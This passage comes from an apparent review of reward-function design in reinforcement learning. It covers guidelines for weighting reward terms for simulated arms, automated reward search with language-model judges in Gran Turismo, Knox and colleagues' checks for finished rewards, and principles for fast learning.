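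The ratings also show that video is a poor guide to performance on some tasks. Raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on assistive tasks and 0.26 on humanoid ones. Contact force isn't visible on video, so neither the raters nor a vision-language model can tell whether a tool is pressing with 3 newtons or 3,000.

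The vision-language model did worst on the policies with the highest scores. Its ratings of these policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Part of that gap may come from the benchmark scores, which can reward strange movement. But if the model cannot distinguish good policies from very good ones, a search that relies on it will stop improving once its policies are good.

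### Racing without a metric

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to produce a good racing driver from the single instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the software kept the five with the highest TAC scores and trained an agent on each. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, and one of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

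The 20 short training runs in one search add up to about four full runs. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The researchers repeated the search ten times and compared the resulting drivers with GT Sophy, which beats top human players and uses a reward that experts refined over a long time.

| Version | Drivers within the limits on collisions and leaving the track | Drivers with a better average finish than GT Sophy |
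|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with a language model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments made the largest difference to safe driving. All 200 of the language model's rewards included terms for collisions and for leaving the track, but without a person's comments, the model often gave these terms too little influence.

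The vision-language model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, close to the 79% agreement among the judges themselves. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, so it depended heavily on recorded data such as speed and position. The TAC filter probably contributed little, because it predicted the better reward reliably only after about 100 comparisons and each round added ten.

### When retuning the weights is enough

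The Gran Turismo study also directly tests whether a poor reward has the wrong terms or only the wrong weights. The generated rewards used similar terms. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of each one to match their best reward, its correlation with the best reward averaged close to 1.

They then took the final rewards of two searches that had gone badly, adjusted only the weights in this way, and trained new agents. One agent improved. The other finished higher than before but collided more. It also drove worse than the agent trained on the reward that its own reward had been adjusted to match, even though the two rewards were almost perfectly correlated.

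One likely reason is that the correlation covers only driving recorded while a single agent was training, and a new agent may reach situations outside those recordings. Rare events such as collisions also have little effect on a correlation over thousands of ordinary moments, although they greatly affect the result. Two cases are too few to show how often new weights are enough. The test also required a good reward to copy, which a designer with a new task does not have.

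### Where the exchange rate ends up

Automated search solves the balancing problem for terms that only guide learning, because it optimizes their weights directly for the task metric. The resulting weights may work only in one learning context, and finding them can take a hundred training runs, but the designer does not have to make any further judgement.

When a term describes something the designer wants, a search over weights still leaves the designer to decide how much it should count in the metric. Success in the simulated arm's button task changed little over a wide range of effort weights, so a search scored on success alone would not favor the weights that make the arm move like a person's. If the metric also included effort, the designer would again have to decide how much effort a successful press is worth.

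The trade-off between terms may still be easier to judge with a metric or with comparisons between runs. Both cover whole runs, so the designer does not have to work out how rewards add up over hundreds of steps. In the food-and-water grid of Booth and colleagues, many people wrote rewards under which the best policy was to stand at the water and drink. Nobody would have preferred that run to one in which the agent ate, so checking the reward with TAC would have exposed the mistake before any training. But the designer has to think of including such a run, and agents often find behaviour that nobody thought of.

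Comparisons and search can also be combined. In its original form, REvolve scores each reward by asking people to compare videos of the trained agents, so they judge new behaviour as it appears. But every round of the search needs more of their time, so the automated versions use a model as the judge.

When a model ranks a fast driver with one collision above a slower, cleaner one, the ranking implies a trade-off between speed and collisions that nobody wrote down. The designer can't read this trade-off as a weight, and it may change when the model is updated. People can supply the preferences instead, but they don't always agree. The ten people who judged the Gran Turismo drivers knew the game and had the same instruction, but disagreed on about one pair in five.

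## What design guidance exists and how far it reaches

In 2025, Selder and colleagues wrote that they knew of no guidelines for designing and balancing reward terms in practical interaction tasks, especially with complex muscle-driven models. More general guidance already existed. Knox and colleagues had published a list of checks for reward functions in 2021, and a group at Brown University had published principles for fast learning in 2022, but neither would help a designer decide which weight to change when a simulated arm stops short of a button. Selder and colleagues proposed five guidelines for that purpose.

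### Five guidelines for simulated arms

Selder and colleagues drew the guidelines from their experiments with missing terms and different weights. Designers should follow them in this order:

1. Add a guiding term, such as a distance penalty.
2. Add a bonus for completing the task.
3. Adjust the bonus weight. If the bonus ends the trial, raise the weight when the agent reaches the target but does not finish, and lower it when training takes too many steps. If the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, keep the weight low and adjust it for accuracy.
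4. Train without an effort term first, and add one only if the movement is unstable.
5. Balance effort against distance. If the agent does not approach the target, lower the effort weight or raise the distance weight. If the movement is unstable, do the opposite.

These steps contain no numbers, but their order matters. In the pointing task, agents trained on distance alone trembled, and adding the bonus reduced the trembling. A designer who skipped the second step might add an effort term to fix a problem that the bonus would have solved.

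The two remedies in the fifth guideline have different effects. With weights of 8, 1 and 1 for bonus, distance and effort, halving the effort weight gives 8, 1 and 0.5, while doubling the distance weight gives 8, 2 and 1. Both double the weight of distance relative to effort, but the second also halves the bonus relative to distance. That hardly matters in the button task, where a wide range of bonus weights worked, but it could matter where the bonus is barely large enough.

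### Typing and remote control

Selder and colleagues then applied the guidelines to two new tasks. In the first, the arm had to press keys on a keyboard, and the agent received the position of each key directly instead of through simulated vision. A correct press ended the episode, so they chose a large bonus weight of 30. In the second, the arm had to push a joystick to park a toy car in a marked box. The reward had two distance terms, one from the finger to the joystick and one from the car to the box. The agent could collect the bonus at every step that the car was in the box, so they gave it a weight of 1.

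| Reward | Typing: wrong characters | Remote control: success |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and bonus | At most 10% | 100% |
| Distance, bonus and effort | Below 20% | Not tested |
| Distance only | Above 75% | 40% |
| Bonus only | Above 75% | 0% |

The typing agent trained for 2 million steps, while an earlier system had needed 5 million steps and two-stage training to bring the error rate below 10%. In the remote-control task, a second bonus for touching the joystick kept success at 100% and made the car move slightly faster.

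These results support the first two guidelines well, since removing either term greatly reduced performance in both tasks. The third has weaker support because Selder and colleagues report only one bonus weight for each task, so a weight of 1 might also have worked for typing. The effort term did not help in typing, which fits the fourth guideline, but neither task needed the rebalancing described in the fifth. The remote-control percentages also come from only ten episodes per agent, and a policy with a 75% success rate would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

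The two bonus weights differ less in practice than they appear to. If the car reaches the box halfway through a ten-second episode that runs at 20 steps a second, a bonus of 1 per step adds up to 100, more than three times the bonus for a key press.

### How the advice changed with the tasks

Earlier in 2025, Selder and colleagues published four guidelines based on the button task alone. The first called the completion bonus "the fundamental element of the reward function", and the second recommended a guiding term only for complex scenarios, such as those involving vision. The later guidelines put the guiding term first and don't limit it to complex scenarios.

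The button task could not show which term was more important, because success stayed below 25% when either the bonus or the distance term was removed. The original order of importance was therefore a judgement, and results from the new tasks were reasons to change it. In tracking, Selder and colleagues found the bonus mostly unnecessary when the reward already included distance. In typing, the bonus alone failed even though the agent did not use vision.

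The later guidelines do not fully reflect these results either. The second still recommends a bonus for every task, including tracking. The first recommends a separate guiding term, although tracking worked well with the bonus alone. A more cautious rule fits all five tasks. The agent needs frequent information about whether it is improving, and the reward must distinguish finishing from being close whenever finishing also requires something else, such as applying force or holding still. A single term can sometimes meet both requirements.

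The advice to add reward terms that guide the agent doesn't suit every task. In Booth and colleagues' food-and-water grid, agents could learn without such terms, and the ones people added often made the reward function specify the wrong task.

The earlier paper's guidelines recommend normalising the effort and guiding terms so that their sizes are comparable. The later paper's guidelines omit this step, but a designer whose terms start in different units would still need it.

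### Building the guidelines into a tool

*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for training simulated arms with a reward derived from the guidelines. The user sets weights for four terms: distance, a bonus for each target, a bonus for finishing the whole sequence, and effort. To help the user compare weights, the tool shows the smallest and largest possible value of each term for the current task.

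The tool's distance term also avoids a weakness of the button task, where pressing one button brings a new distance penalty for the next. The term is the distance from the finger to the current target plus the distances between all the remaining targets. This total already includes the distance to the next target, so reaching one doesn't increase the penalty.

Published screenshots of the tool show weights of 1 for distance, 10 for finishing and 0 for effort, in line with the fourth guideline. A policy trained on the default pointing task followed Fitts's law, under which people take longer to reach smaller or more distant targets. If that policy also had no effort penalty, the result suggests that human-like timing does not require one. However, the tool can add noise that grows with the strength of the muscle signals, which would give an agent that has to hold its finger still a reason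 to avoid strong signals even without a penalty.

Bhattarai and colleagues tested the tool in a two-hour workshop with 12 interaction researchers, eight of them novices in reinforcement learning. All 12 completed a training run, and eight said they were satisfied with the result. Most of the improvements participants suggested involved changing the reward weights, for example to reduce jitter. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the reward design contributed to these results, as opposed to the interface or the short training times. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that the weights still need careful tuning and leave systematic testing of which settings work to future research.

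Faster training may help designers as much as better advice. On the same computer, training on the standard pointing task took 6.9 hours with the older software and 36 minutes with the new tool, partly because the new tool's agent receives the target's position directly. At 36 minutes a run, trying 25 combinations of weights takes 15 hours.

### Eight checks for a finished reward

Knox and colleagues list checks for a reward function that someone has already written. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

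| Check | Sign of a problem | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of acting, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed such a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | People and the reward rank two runs differently | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
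| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept | All 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent earns more by misbehaving | A racing car kept to the middle of the track because its reward favoured this |
| 5. Missing outcomes | No term measures something people care about | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
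| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's performance | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper omits details such as the discount factor, step length or conditions for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

The checks can rule out a set of weights, but they cannot show which of two passing sets is better. Knox and colleagues applied them only to driving and hoped that others would try them on many more tasks. For most papers, they had to write to the authors for missing details. Two later methods develop parts of the list. The alignment score of Muslimani and colleagues turns the second check into a number, and Shi and Knox designed their procedure to prevent redundant terms and mismatched preferences.

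The first guideline for simulated arms conflicts with the first check. The arm's reward fails that check because it uses a plain distance penalty, a form of shaping that isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Selder and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether their guiding terms bias the agent's behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how serious a rare mistake would be. If the simulated arm presses every button, a slight bias in its route may be harmless. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A designer's tests might never include such a pedestrian.

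A designer can follow both sets of advice by writing the true reward and the guiding terms separately. For the arm, the designer could then adjust the distance weight freely, but changing the effort weight would change the task if low-effort movement is part of the goal.

### Principles for fast learning

Two reward functions can favour the same policy and still differ in how quickly an agent learns it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested this in a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. They generated about 10 million random reward functions and found 5,000 whose best policy was the intended one. Agents trained on those 5,000 learned at very different speeds.

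Researchers have identified two useful properties of reward functions. The first is a large *action gap*, the difference in expected return between the best action and the second best. The second is a low *subjective discount*, the lowest discount factor at which the reward still favours the same policy. A low value means the agent doesn't have to look far ahead.

Sowerby and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates reward values between −1 and 1 with these properties. For the grid, it produced −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, in place of the usual −0.04, 1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was correct 88,364 times, about 6% more often than under the usual reward (83,666 times).

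From these and other experiments they drew three principles:

- Penalise every step instead of rewarding only the goal.
- If the reward includes subgoals, make their rewards rise as the agent gets closer to the goal.
- Use a different reward in every state only if the values are carefully chosen.

The first principle comes from an example with a line of 60 squares, a goal at one end and a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the agent starts at the far end, 59 moves from the goal, and wastes one move. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the return falls from 0.95⁵⁹ to 0.95⁶⁰, a loss of about 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, the wasted move adds one more penalty at the end of the trip, discounted to 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The action gap is therefore 20 times as large with the step penalty.

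Part of that advantage comes from the limit on the size of rewards. A goal reward of 20 would produce exactly the same gaps as the step penalty, because every policy's return would be 20 higher than under the step penalty. The rest comes from the agent's starting estimates. If they begin at zero, penalties push the agent to try new actions, while a reward of zero does not.

Zhou and colleagues later saw how much an agent's initial value estimates matter. When the estimates started at zero, the agent learned far more slowly with one of their shaped rewards than with a simple step penalty, so they repeated the comparison with very high initial estimates to make it fairer.

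Poorly chosen subgoal rewards can slow learning. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the same line. Giving each the same reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary square, made learning slower than having no subgoals. Rewards that rose towards the goal made learning much faster.

These experiments used small, simple worlds and mainly one algorithm, Q-learning. The program also needs a complete model of the environment and the policy the agent is supposed to learn, and a designer seldom has both. Zhou and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers, later called the approach impractical for this reason. The principles also don't help a designer balance outcomes, because choosing the target policy already settles every trade-off.

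A step penalty can encourage an agent to fail when failure ends the episode. In the tiered-reward example with lava, a penalty of 0.9 per step gave the agent a higher return for falling in than for wandering.

### Why no set of weights can be universal

If two people compare the same two runs and prefer different ones, no weights can satisfy them both, because a reward can rank only one run higher.

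One person can also need different weights for different tasks. Imagine a delivery robot that earns 1 for each delivery and loses w for each unit of energy:

- **Medicine, up a hill.** The trip takes 50 units, and the designer wants the robot to make it. This requires 1 − 50w > 0, so w must be below 0.02.
- **A snack, on flat ground.** A slow trip takes 2 units and succeeds 90% of the time. A fast one takes 6 units and always succeeds. The designer thinks the extra reliability is not worth the energy. This requires 0.9 − 2w > 1 − 6w, so w must be above 0.025.

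No single value of w works for both tasks, because delivering medicine is worth more than delivering a snack. The designer could keep w fixed and raise the bonus for medicine, but that still means choosing a new ratio between the bonus and w for each task.

As a partial solution, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that the terms can be added without weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. The designer would still need prices for outcomes such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, and people would disagree about those prices. A distance term that exists only to guide learning has no natural price.

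Zhou and colleagues also start from the view that no preference over behaviour is universal. They ask, for example, whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher risk of hitting an obstacle. Their tiered rewards work in any environment of the right kind only because they leave this trade-off open.

### What can carry over

The weights on terms that only guide learning need not reflect anyone's preferences, so the argument against universal weights does not apply to them. A general rule for choosing these weights is possible in principle, although the best values may still depend on the algorithm.

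A design procedure can also carry over to other tasks even when specific weights do not. The five guidelines led to bonus weights of 30 for typing and 1 for remote control, and both worked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that its automated recipe still did well on tasks its developers had not used to build it.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of models that write and repair code, gives similar advice. It recommends starting with the most reliable check available, such as a compiler or a set of tests. If that check gives feedback only at the end, the survey suggests keeping it as the main reward and adding guiding signals, the same structure as the arm's bonus and distance terms.

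Specific weights may also carry over within a family of similar tasks. In the experiments of Selder and colleagues, a bonus weight of 0.5 worked in the button task with most effort models, and weights from 0.125 to 1 worked in the tracking task. So 0.5 is a reasonable first guess for a similar arm and task, but not for a walking robot whose reward terms have different units.

### What researchers have not yet tested

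Some gaps in the guidance exist because nobody has collected the evidence. Selder and colleagues point out that researchers rarely report the rewards that failed. A published weight of 8 might be the only value that worked or the first one the designer tried, and readers usually can't tell which. The 517 policies that Selder and colleagues released are an exception, since they include many failures.

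Selder and colleagues also note the lack of shared tasks for comparing rewards fairly. Two papers on simulated arms may differ in the body model, the noise, the rules for ending an episode and the learning algorithm, so a difference in their results is weak evidence about the weights. Benchmarks for automated reward design now provide common tasks. *RDA*, for example, compares its generated rewards with those that benchmark developers wrote by hand. But such comparisons use the handwritten reward as a fixed baseline and don't test which way of writing rewards by hand works best.

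The most direct test of design guidance would give it to some designers and not to others. Muslimani and colleagues tested their alignment score this way, with 11 people. Selder, Knox, Sowerby and their colleagues did not do so for their own advice. The food-and-water grid would suit such a trial because software can calculate whether each submitted reward describes the right task. Researchers could give half the participants the eight checks and count how many people in each group submit a valid reward.
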